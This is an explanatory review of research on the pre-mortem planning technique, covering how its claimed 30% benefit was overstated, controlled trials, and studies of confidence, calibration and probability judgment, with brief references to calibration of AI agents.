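Some participants may have benefited more than others. Rollier and Turner split the sample in half by how often people used the past tense in the backward-looking session. The half who used it more averaged ratings of 63.2 for their backward-looking plans and 59.8 for their forward-looking ones. The other half's backward-looking plans were rated slightly lower than their forward-looking ones, at 54.5 against 56.4. Rollier and Turner suggest that the technique helps people who can fully imagine themselves in the future. But they chose this split after the experiment, and the people who used the past tense more also wrote better plans when looking forward, so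 using it may just be a sign of greater skill or effort.

This trial provides little direct evidence about failure, because everyone in the backward-looking session was explaining a success. Those participants also knew that the company had done well, while the others did not. Rollier and Turner proposed something very close to a pre-mortem 15 years before Klein's article. They suggested asking the planners of a large computer system to imagine that it was already in use and had failed. They predicted that this would help the planners identify more possible problems, but did not test the prediction.

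### How "more reasons" became "correct reasons"

In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But in the 1989 experiment, researchers counted people's reasons without checking whether they were correct. Checking would require knowing why the event really happened and comparing each reason with the real causes. Without that check, a longer list could mean more correct reasons or more wrong ones. If four of someone's ten reasons are correct and they add three wrong ones, the list grows by 30% but the share of correct reasons falls from 40% to 31%.

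Klein's version then spread to other fields. In 2017 the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run US Department of Energy sites, recommended pre-mortems in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The group attached Klein's article and said the studies cited in it had shown an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. Klein had cited one study, which concerned reasons for events in general.

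The 30% figure reached machine learning through advice to people who build systems that learn by interacting with users. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) recommends a pre-mortem and repeats the figure with the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), by the DeepMind researchers Mathewson and Pilarski, contains almost the same passage without that word and cites both the 1989 article and Klein. Its wording is closer to the original result, but it still says people became better able to identify reasons, while the experiment showed only that they gave more of them.

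Other writers leave out the number but keep or broaden the claim. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a paper on using AI to help people reflect before meetings, states that pre-mortems "have been shown to improve collaborative outcomes", but a count of reasons can't support a claim about how well teams do. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, more cautiously says that people find it easier to think of "plausible reasons" for an event they imagine has occurred. This still slightly overstates the 1989 study, because nobody had judged whether the reasons were plausible. The 30% figure appears in a management article, a nuclear contractors' report and two machine-learning papers, but all four rely on the same experiment.

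### Pre-mortems against brainstorming

The best evidence that a pre-mortem finds better causes comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan for upgrading a torpedo and recommend changes. The torpedo had a fuse that set it off on contact with a target, and the upgrade would add one that set it off near a target. Collins describes the procedure in detail.

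The plan came from a real project in which some serious problems had taken people by surprise. The researchers called these problems black swans. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each of the teams' risks for creativity and plausibility. A risk that scored above 70 on both counted as a "quality" risk. The panel also noted which risks matched the black swans.

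The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks, were better at identifying the black swans and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Gallop and colleagues think the method helped because it made people less inclined to ignore awkward facts and more willing to offer different points of view. Observers recorded how often people contributed a new risk, built on someone else's idea, offered a different perspective or criticized an idea.

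These results answer part of the objection to the 1989 study. A team could not raise its score by adding far-fetched or obvious risks, so the pre-mortem teams did more than produce extra text. The match with real events is also the closest any of these trials comes to checking whether the causes people imagine are true.

The results still call for caution. Teammates influence one another, so the effective sample size is the number of teams, which must have been between 17 and 25, or about ten for each method. Gallop's dissertation on the research, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it was not superior in all of them. Every team also worked on the same torpedo, so the result could be specific to that case.

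Gallop and colleagues used a project in which something unexpected had gone badly wrong. That choice favors a method that encourages people to imagine disasters, because some of the disasters they imagine will match what happened. On a project that went smoothly, the same method might produce an equally long list of disasters that never happened. A trial that included 20 projects with surprises and 20 without could show whether pre-mortem teams name more serious risks for the projects that are in danger. The outcome of a project also doesn't reveal every serious danger, because some may have done no harm by luck.

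Brainstorming is also a fairly weak comparison. In Klein's pre-mortem, people write their reasons alone before anyone speaks. In ordinary brainstorming they usually talk from the beginning, and according to the EFCOG report, the most vocal people then dominate. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, cite a 1991 meta-analysis which found that people brainstorming in a group produce fewer unique ideas than people working individually. Some of the pre-mortem's advantage over brainstorming could therefore come from a few minutes of silent writing, which a team can do without imagining that the plan has failed. To test whether imagining failure helps, both groups would have to write alone for the same length of time, one listing why the plan failed and the other why it might fail.

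### Pre-mortems against other ways of checking a plan

Researchers at Michigan Technological University have compared the pre-mortem with two other methods, the first of which was a team's usual way of checking its plan. *Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which 48 members of the university's officer-training corps worked in small teams through six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual method for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. They took no longer overall.

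This study is valuable because the cadets carried out their plans, so the researchers could see the consequences. It also compares the pre-mortem with ordinary practice, which is the choice a busy team faces. But the reported results cover errors and plans and don't include a count of the causes people thought of. The pre-mortem may have helped by revealing new problems, or by making the cadets more careful after a few minutes of thinking about failure.

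The second comparison was with a worst-case method, which is a harder test because it also has people concentrate on how a plan could go wrong. In one experiment, 72 members of university organizations, working individually, each used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. There was no statistically significant difference between the methods in how many reasons for failure people gave, or in how many solutions.

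In another experiment, 82 participants were given a complex plan they had not seen before. All took part in person, some alone and others in groups. This time, people using the pre-mortem gave more reasons for failure than people using the worst-case method. Groups found more solutions than individuals.

The two experiments differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Imagining a failure may help most when people don't know the plan well, because they have no ready list of worries and need a story to get them started. If so, the pre-mortem would help less for the people Klein designed it for, the team that will carry out the plan. The experiment closer to that situation, in which people judged their own group's plan, found no difference in the number of causes.

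In both experiments, researchers sorted the reasons into categories and found that the two methods produced significantly different distributions. So a pre-mortem changed the kinds of reasons people gave even where it didn't increase the number. A team that wants a wider range of reasons may therefore do better to spend half an hour on each method than an hour on one. Neither experiment established which method's reasons were more plausible or more often true.

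Nobody seems to have repeated these counts on a larger scale. Keysor and colleagues, who include a researcher from the earlier Michigan work, ran two later experiments with 53 and 43 students, using a plan for dealing with a possible security breach at a university. Participants wrote down reasons and solutions, but the researchers left the analysis of these, and of forecasts, to future studies. They reported how confident participants were in the plan and how well participants felt they understood it. They still conclude that a small change in procedure "led to better idea generation", which their measurements could not show.

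### What a pre-mortem leaves for others to find

The largest collection of real pre-mortems comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina whose managers adopted the method soon after reading Klein's article. EFCOG reviewed 39 sessions held over almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, between 11 and 60 per session, with an average of 32. A session took about three hours, including time to decide how to deal with each risk. During the identification stage, project teams found one risk every three and a half minutes, according to the report.

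EFCOG concludes that pre-mortems find risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but its report has no controlled comparison to support this. No similar team spent the same three hours on another method, and the pre-mortem always came first, when there were still plenty of obvious risks to name. The Atlantic Council's account of a US defense red team has the same weakness. The team used pre-mortems in a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts and strategies and learned something new every time, but any careful second look might have had the same result.

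The Savannah River records are more informative about what happened after the sessions. Projects there go on to a second review, in which staff use checklists to look for further risks in each part of the work, such as design, permits or testing. They then grade every risk and enter it in a register. Of the 425 risks that reached the registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 from the later reviews. EFCOG reports grades for 19 projects that had reached this stage. If the registers belong to the same 19 projects, and their pre-mortems produced the average of 34 risks per project, the sessions yielded about 650 risks in total. Roughly half of these would then have been dropped before registration, perhaps because they overlapped with others or didn't seem worth tracking.

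EFCOG judged that the 112 risks found in later reviews were split between major, moderate and minor in about the same proportions as those from the pre-mortems, 19% of which were in the two most serious groups. That implies that the specialists in the pre-mortems missed around 20 major risks, even after spending half a day imagining that the project had been a total failure. The later reviewers had the advantage of checklists and knew more about the project by then. Even so, a team at Savannah River that allowed nothing for unnamed causes after its pre-mortem would usually have been wrong.

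## Experiments on confidence in a plan

People who have just listed thirty ways their project could fail may feel less sure that it will succeed. Klein and his colleagues count this as a benefit in itself, because they think planners are usually overconfident. Experiments find that confidence falls after a pre-mortem, but almost nobody has checked whether the lower confidence is more accurate.

### How far confidence falls

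In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu at a university. Their abstract, in the *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* edited by French, Tomaszewski and Zobel, describes five groups: one did a pre-mortem, one listed the plan's pros and cons, one listed only its cons, one wrote a critique, and one served as a baseline. Several times during the session, the students rated their confidence that the plan would succeed.

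Both kinds of list lowered confidence more than the baseline did, and the pre-mortem lowered it the most. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered it about twice as much as either kind of list. The abstract does not include critique among the methods that beat the baseline.

The group that listed only cons is the most useful comparison, because those students also wrote only about problems. Assuming that the plan had failed seems to have lowered confidence more than listing cons did. But listing cons is slightly different from listing reasons for failure, since a plan can be expensive or unpopular and still work. Students may also have taken being told that the plan had failed as a hint that the researchers thought poorly of it, and rated it lower for that reason.

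Keysor and colleagues found a similar fall in confidence with a much simpler plan. Their 53 students imagined an email from the university's IT department about a possible security breach. The email gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100, did one of three exercises, and rated it again. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely and explained why, another imagined that it had succeeded completely and explained why, and the third did an unrelated task.

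The pre-mortem group lost more confidence than the other two (F(2, 51) = 4.02, p = .024). The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and the p-value means that differences this large would occur about 2.4% of the time if the exercises had no effect. The reported effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Students' ratings of how well they understood the plan followed a similar pattern, but that result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = .077). Only the pre-mortem group differed from the filler group, so imagining success did not reliably raise confidence.

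In the second experiment, all 43 students did a pre-mortem, some alone and some working with others on the reasons and solutions. Neither confidence (p = .772) nor understanding (p = .124) differed significantly between the two conditions. The poster gives an F of 0.85 for confidence, which doesn't match its p-value. The correct F is probably 0.085, but neither value would be significant. Keysor and colleagues take the result as a sign that working in a group did no harm, but with only about 21 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference.

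The largest body of evidence comes from *Problems with Premortems*, in which Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report a pilot and three preregistered studies (studies whose plans were recorded in advance), with 2,345 people in all. They asked people about their own performance instead of somebody else's plan. In the first study, 937 people made predictions about the professional basketball playoffs. In the other two, 708 people made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot predicted how well they would solve anagrams.

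Participants then imagined a result and wrote at least two reasons for it. Some imagined doing badly (the pre-mortem) and others imagined doing well, which the researchers called a "preparade". A third group in each study either imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Confidence was lower after the pre-mortem, especially compared with the preparade.

That last comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a pre-mortem, because imagining success may have raised confidence. Keysor and colleagues found no reliable rise, but with about 18 people in each group they could easily have missed one. A team deciding whether to hold a pre-mortem needs to know how it compares with doing nothing, or with an ordinary review of the plan.

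A version of the work by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer appeared under the same title in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* (2022). Gandhi's 2025 CV lists a writing prize for it but no journal article. The direction of the effect is still fairly secure, since three overlapping groups of researchers found it using very different tasks.

### What people do after losing confidence

The fall in confidence may not last. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins also had students write solutions to the problems they had found, and Collins reports that confidence then rose most in the pre-mortem group. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the pre-mortem group had lost the most confidence.

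Whether the rise in confidence was justified depends on whether the solutions can be carried out. Suppose a student fears that the university will run out of masks and suggests ordering more. That improves the plan, and should raise the student's confidence in it, only if suppliers still have masks. Klein's version of the exercise ends with repairs to the plan, so a team that gives its estimate at the end may be almost as hopeful as when it started. It would be safer to ask for two estimates, one for the plan as it stands and one for the plan with only the repairs that somebody has agreed to make.

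Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer gave participants a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction. People who had done a pre-mortem did no more of this than other participants. They were also more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. The researchers call this a self-serving bias and warn that reducing one bias may worsen another.

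The pre-mortem group may not have been wrong about the causes. Luck does decide many basketball games, and people who imagined success may have given themselves too much credit. The experiments show that the exercise changes which explanations people give, but not which group's explanations were more accurate. The change could still be harmful in practice, because people who expect to lose through bad luck have little reason to prepare.

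Teams working on longer projects may respond differently. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. The teams did take steps to improve their results after a pre-mortem, and members got better at seeing each other's point of view over the semester. They had months to act and teammates to answer to, whereas most of Gandhi's participants were strangers doing a short online task.

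Even on a long project, a team may not fix the problems that a premortem identifies. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, on year-long projects to make a computer game. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, but surprisingly few teams made their games simpler. If a team keeps an overambitious plan after identifying the problem, its estimate of success should stay low, however many remedies it has written down.

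### When a fall in confidence improves an estimate

A person is overconfident if their average confidence is higher than their success rate. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, a study of puzzle solving, gives the example of someone who solves 12 of 18 puzzles (66.7%) but has an average confidence of 80%. This person is overconfident by 13.3 percentage points. If their confidence fell by more than that, they would be underconfident.

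The Brier score puts a price on going too far. If a plan's true chance of success is p and a forecaster states f, the expected score is:

2 × [p(1 − p) + (f − p)²]

The forecaster can change only the second part, the squared distance between the stated chance and the true one. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of success, and four people each lose 20 points of confidence after the same pre-mortem.

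| Confidence before | Confidence after | Expected score before | Expected score after | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.48 | Better |
| 70% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.56 | Worse |
| 40% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.80 | Much worse |

The person who started at 80% was overconfident by exactly 20 points, so the fall corrected the whole error. The person who started at 70% was overconfident by 10 points, so the same fall left them underconfident by 10. The other two were not overconfident, so the fall made their estimates less accurate. An experiment that recorded only the average fall would show the same 20-point "reduction in overconfidence" for all four.

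To apply this test to the flu plan or the password plan, researchers would need to know how likely each was to succeed. Keysor and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are overconfident about when they will finish tasks. These findings make it reasonable to expect some overconfidence here, but they don't show how much there was about a plan to email students about passwords. It is also unclear whether success would mean that every student changes their password in time or that nobody breaks into the network. A student who rates such a plan at 70 out of 100 may mean only that they are fairly confident, not that a specific outcome has a 70% chance.

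When everyone judges the same plan, researchers also can't tell whether an exercise lowers confidence more in bad plans than in good ones. A useful exercise should do this, because it improves resolution as well as calibration, while lowering confidence in every plan by 20 points can improve only calibration.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) studied AI systems that write computer code and rescaled their confidence scores to match how often their programs ran correctly. Brier scores improved substantially on two sets of programming tasks, but the new probabilities were hardly better than assigning every task the overall success rate. Most of the improvement came from correcting the general level of confidence, which a team could also do by looking up how often similar projects succeed.

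To test whether a pre-mortem helps people tell plans that will work from plans that will fail, researchers could take twenty old plans, ten that worked and ten that failed, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to rate their confidence in each plan before and after the exercise. If confidence fell by 30 points for the failed plans and by 5 for the successful ones, the pre-mortem would be helping.

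### Who has checked confidence against results

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer were in the best position to compare predictions with outcomes. Basketball, fantasy football and anagrams all produce results, and the researchers paid participants according to their results in every study except the one on health goals, so they had the data. Their poster reports lower confidence and describes it as a correction of overconfidence, but does not include this comparison.

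Even the group averages would be informative for one of their measures. Some participants predicted which quarter of the field they would finish in, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). The true average must be about 2.5, because each quarter contains the same number of people. If a group's average prediction fell from 3.0 to 2.6, the group would have become more realistic overall, and if it fell to 2.0, the group would have become too pessimistic. The averages still wouldn't show whether the right people had lowered their predictions.

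The other pre-mortem studies do not report whether confidence matched results. Participants judged the flu and password plans without carrying them out. The game developers and the Michigan cadets on their outdoor course did carry out their plans, but the reported findings concern plans and errors.

Research on a related method did compare predictions with actual completion times. *Backward planning* describes four experiments in which some people planned a task by starting from the finished goal and working back through the steps. These people predicted later completion dates than those who planned forwards or in any order they liked, and in the fourth experiment their predictions were also less biased. This is encouraging for looking back from the end, but the planners imagined finishing the task, not failing at it. People also tend to finish later than they expect, so almost any method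 that makes their predictions later will seem to improve accuracy.

An experiment with AI agents comes closer to testing a focus on failure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely they were to succeed at tasks and compared the answers with the results. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods tested. However, agents that overestimated their success rate by 55 points could become much less confident before they became underconfident. The agents were also looking for faults that might exist, whereas a pre-mortem tells people that the plan has already failed.

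### People who already expect failure

Klein designed the pre-mortem for the start of a project, when the team is usually hopeful. But some people, whom psychologists call "defensive pessimists", set their expectations low to protect themselves against disappointment, and they may perform just as well as optimists. The person who starts at 40% in the table above could be one of them. A pre-mortem would give that person more reasons for a belief that is already too pessimistic.

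Too much pessimism can lead to bad decisions as well as bad scores. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems on US defense plans, warn that participants can water down a strategy or delay it "in a futile effort to minimize all risk". They add that a plan with very little risk may also offer little benefit.

The same difficulty arises with AI, because people start from different estimates. Suppose one person thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, another thinks it more likely than not, and the true chance is somewhere in between. A session that makes both more worried may bring the first closer to the truth, but it will take the second further away. The group's average worry would rise whether or not its members' estimates became more accurate.

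One remedy is to make people explain both why a forecast might be too high and why it might be too low. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a pre-mortem that instructs a language model to imagine that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong, first in one direction and then in the other, and to work out what people had missed in each case. A human team could do something similar by spending ten minutes explaining a failure and ten minutes explaining a success before anyone gives a number. Keysor and colleagues used both exercises but gave them to different students.

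Spending equal time on both stories removes the built-in push toward failure, but it could create a different bias when the outcome is rare. A forecaster might correctly give an event a 1% chance. After spending ten minutes explaining how it happened and ten explaining why it never did, the same forecaster may see the two possibilities as much closer to equally likely than they are.

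## Experiments on how listing causes changes probability judgments

Most of the pre-mortem studies measured how confident people felt about a plan. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also asked people to estimate the probability of events after reading, imagining or writing down ways those events could happen. These experiments rarely involve a project or a team, but they come closer to showing how a list of causes affects probability estimates. In several of them, the researchers knew the right answer.

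### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978 using a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. College students saw a tree for a car that would not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". For every 100 trips that a starting failure delayed, the students estimated how many delays each branch caused.

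Two other groups of students saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers told every group that the named branches probably did not cover everything. Students who fully allowed for this would have put the missing branches' share under "all other problems", but they put only a little of it there. The researchers later repeated the test with professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

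| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the removed causes' share went to the causes still listed. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, the share that students attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries.

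With the same three branches missing, the mechanics in Slovic and colleagues' data moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", and the students only 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but these figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better than that. There were only 29 mechanics, so the comparison is rough, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which compares experts with laypeople, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

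A second study had people judge the overall probability that a car would fail to start. Those who saw a short tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one. The tree contained no information about how often cars break down, so the length of the list alone had changed their estimates.

A pre-mortem team that starts with five causes of failure, like the students with the short tree, probably allows too little for the causes it has left out. When its list grows to ten, its estimate of the probability of failure will tend to rise, which helps if the estimate was too low. But people also assign more probability to a cause simply because it is listed, and they would do so even if the first estimate had been right.

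Nobody compared these answers with garage records. The figures in the last column come from people who saw the full tree, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. Even with the full tree, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery, and mechanics attributed 41%.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the small "other" category. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't list. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a loose battery cable under "battery" when the tree's designer meant it to go elsewhere. Or they may trust the designer to have included everything important, which would be a sensible inference. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failure to think of missing causes was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that confusion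 over categories could make it worse.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true and not B is:

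P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and B. Listing the specific forms of an event instead of describing it in general terms, which psychologists call unpacking, can increase its support because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes others more prominent.

Suppose the team replacing the hospital's record software gives "we miss the deadline" a support of 2 and "we meet the deadline" a support of 8. It will put the chance of a miss at 2/10, or 20%. Someone then describes the same failure as "we miss the deadline because the supplier is late, because the data transfer fails, because the staff are untrained, or for any other reason". If the team gives each of these four parts a support of 1, the total is 4, and the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33%.

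In the invented example, 30 of every 100 such hospitals miss the deadline, so naming three causes brings the team's estimate close to the right answer. But naming more causes would keep raising the estimate. With nine named causes and "any other reason", each with a support of 1, the judged probability would be 10/18, or 56%.

Unpacking the alternative, which a pre-mortem does not do, has the opposite effect. If the team also lists the ways it could meet the deadline, and this doubles the support for success from 8 to 16, the judged probability of failure under the four-part description falls back to 4/20, or 20%.

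The theory also implies that people who judge each cause separately will usually give probabilities that add up to more than their estimate for the whole. An experiment with 32 men who had experience planning searches for missing people found both effects. They read about a fictional lost person and estimated the chance that he or she was outside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the area gave higher estimates than those who first considered scenarios in which the person was still inside it. Most of the planners also gave the separate scenarios probabilities that added up to more than their estimate for the whole. The psychologist Philip Tetlock saw a similar inflation when political experts worked through scenarios.

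Tversky and Koehler report that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies, such as how many of 100 hospitals will miss a deadline, than when they judge the probability of a single case. Frequency questions are therefore worth using, but they don't eliminate the excess, which also appeared when the students with the fault tree estimated how many of 100 delays each fault caused.

### When more detail makes an event seem less likely

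In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking an event into typical cases did not change its judged probability, while unpacking it into atypical cases lowered it. Support theory, as it stood then, could not explain either result.

An earlier experiment suggests how this happens. Students judged "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. They probably judged the longer description mainly by its examples, so they may not have thought of heart disease and cancer, which "natural cause" alone would have brought to mind.

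In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that spelling out an event can often make it seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. They attribute this to a loss of simplicity, because a long description takes more effort to take in and people treat that effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

These findings suggest that listing disasters does not always raise estimates, contrary to a common worry. A red team report full of exotic attacks could worry readers less than a single plain sentence would. The hospital's managers, who already know that suppliers are often late, may also learn nothing from seeing this in a list. How people make the estimate matters too. They may lower it if they judge the overall chance of failure from a list of strange examples, but they will probably overestimate if they rate each example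 separately and add up the ratings.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

In a pre-mortem, people imagine a failure and explain it. John Carroll separated these two steps in experiments reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. Some students in each group also explained the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

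In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ.

Carter won, so imagining his victory moved students toward the correct answer and imagining Ford's moved them away from it. Neither group received any information about the voters. Anyone who judged the technique by the Carter group alone would have concluded that it improves forecasts.

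Carroll explains his results with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event to be likely when examples of it come to mind easily. This often works because common events are usually easier to remember, but it misleads people when examples are memorable for some other reason. In research that Slovic and colleagues summarize, Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. The researchers found that newspapers gave homicide far more space than disease.

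Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an improbable hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms could escape and cause harm, and soon regretted it. According to one account Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". The public may still have been right to worry more than before, but the amount of discussion was poor evidence that it was, because frightening stories spread whether or not they are probable.

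### Reasons against one's own answer

The strongest laboratory evidence that writing reasons can improve calibration comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). The researchers gave volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer to each and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct.

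Each person answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong it was. Results from 68 people showed a clear improvement:

| | Ordinary questions | After writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
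| Brier score, counting both outcomes | 0.49 | 0.42 |

On the ordinary questions, people scored barely better than the 0.50 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. After writing reasons, they did noticeably better. Koriat and colleagues called their calibration among the best they had ever observed.

Lower confidence accounted for only 2.3 points of the 6.3-point drop in overconfidence. The other 4 points came from more correct answers, although that rise was not statistically significant by itself. Some people probably wrote down the evidence, saw that it favored the other answer and switched. A pre-mortem team is less able to improve this way because it usually starts with one plan and judges only whether that plan will work.

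A further experiment with 200 people tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, some people wrote one reason supporting it, some one reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, which suggests that people think of those without prompting. Writing a reason against the chosen answer significantly improved calibration. Writing one of each produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance.

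That last result casts some doubt on balancing a story of failure with a story of success. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote reasons for and against their answer, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. A team that explains success and then failure might similarly write "it worked because the staff were well trained" followed by "it failed because the staff were not quite well trained enough". Even writing a single opposing reason was hard. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people asked to do this because they had written only or mostly reasons in favor of their answer.

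Hirt and Markman (1995) argue in *Multiple Explanation* that explaining any plausible alternative to the expected outcome, not just its exact opposite, prompts people to think of several more. For the hospital, a useful alternative to "the new system works on time" might be "the hospital opens with half the departments still on paper", which is neither a success nor a disaster.

In Koriat's method, people had to argue against the answer they had chosen, so someone who chose Rome had to argue against Rome. A pre-mortem makes everyone explain why the project might fail, including people who already expect it to. To follow Koriat's method, a leader would ask the optimists why the project might fail and the pessimists why it might succeed.

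### A test on trial lawyers

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tried the technique on plans that people care about rather than trivia questions. Their participants were lawyers in 44 US states who had a case due for trial within a year. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and gave the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers contacted the lawyers again after their cases had ended and were able to compare 481 predictions with results.

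Before estimating their probability of achieving their goals, 212 of the lawyers were asked why they might fall short, and the other 269 were not. The average estimate was 64.3% in both groups. Lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases, so they were overconfident by roughly seven points, and thinking about failure had not changed that. Lawyers who gave estimates above 60% were clearly overconfident in both groups.

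The failure to find an effect is informative because the sample was large and the outcomes were real. It does not count directly against pre-mortems, because the lawyers considered why they might fail rather than imagining that they had failed. The request was also undemanding. Of those who gave reasons, 42% gave only one, and 18 lawyers in the group that had to give reasons first gave none.

Another possible explanation is that the lawyers listed weaknesses they already knew about, which gave them no new reason to change their estimates. Most of their reasons concerned the facts of the case, unpredictable judges and juries, or witnesses, and a lawyer preparing for trial has probably thought about all of these. Only 3% of the lawyers' first reasons concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. Gandhi's participants similarly tended to blame imagined failures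 on things outside their control.

### When reasons are hard to find

*Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004) reports that students who listed twelve reasons they might do badly in an exam were more confident than those who listed three. The study's 227 psychology students listed either three or twelve things that might lead them to do well or badly in a real exam, while a comparison group listed nothing. Some students did this 28 days before the exam, some a few minutes before it, and others after learning their grades.

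Four weeks before an exam, students who listed nothing rated their likelihood of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, while those who listed three reasons for failure rated it at 6.9. Minutes before the exam, students who listed nothing gave a rating of 7.0. Those who had tried to list twelve reasons for failure gave 8.0, close to the rating from students who listed nothing four weeks before the exam.

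The students asked to list twelve reasons for failure wrote more, nearly ten on average, but they found the task hard. Sanna and Schwarz argue that the students took this difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely. The pattern reversed for reasons for success, where being asked for twelve lowered confidence about as much as being asked for three reasons for failure.

The difficulty in this experiment came from the number of reasons the researchers asked for, since pilot participants had found it hard to list twelve reasons for either success or failure. It therefore did not justify confidence, as a hard search that turns up little sometimes can. In related research on how people judge their own personality, difficulty stopped affecting judgments when people had another explanation for it. This suggests that a facilitator could weaken the effect by warning everyone that the last few reasons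 are always hard to find.

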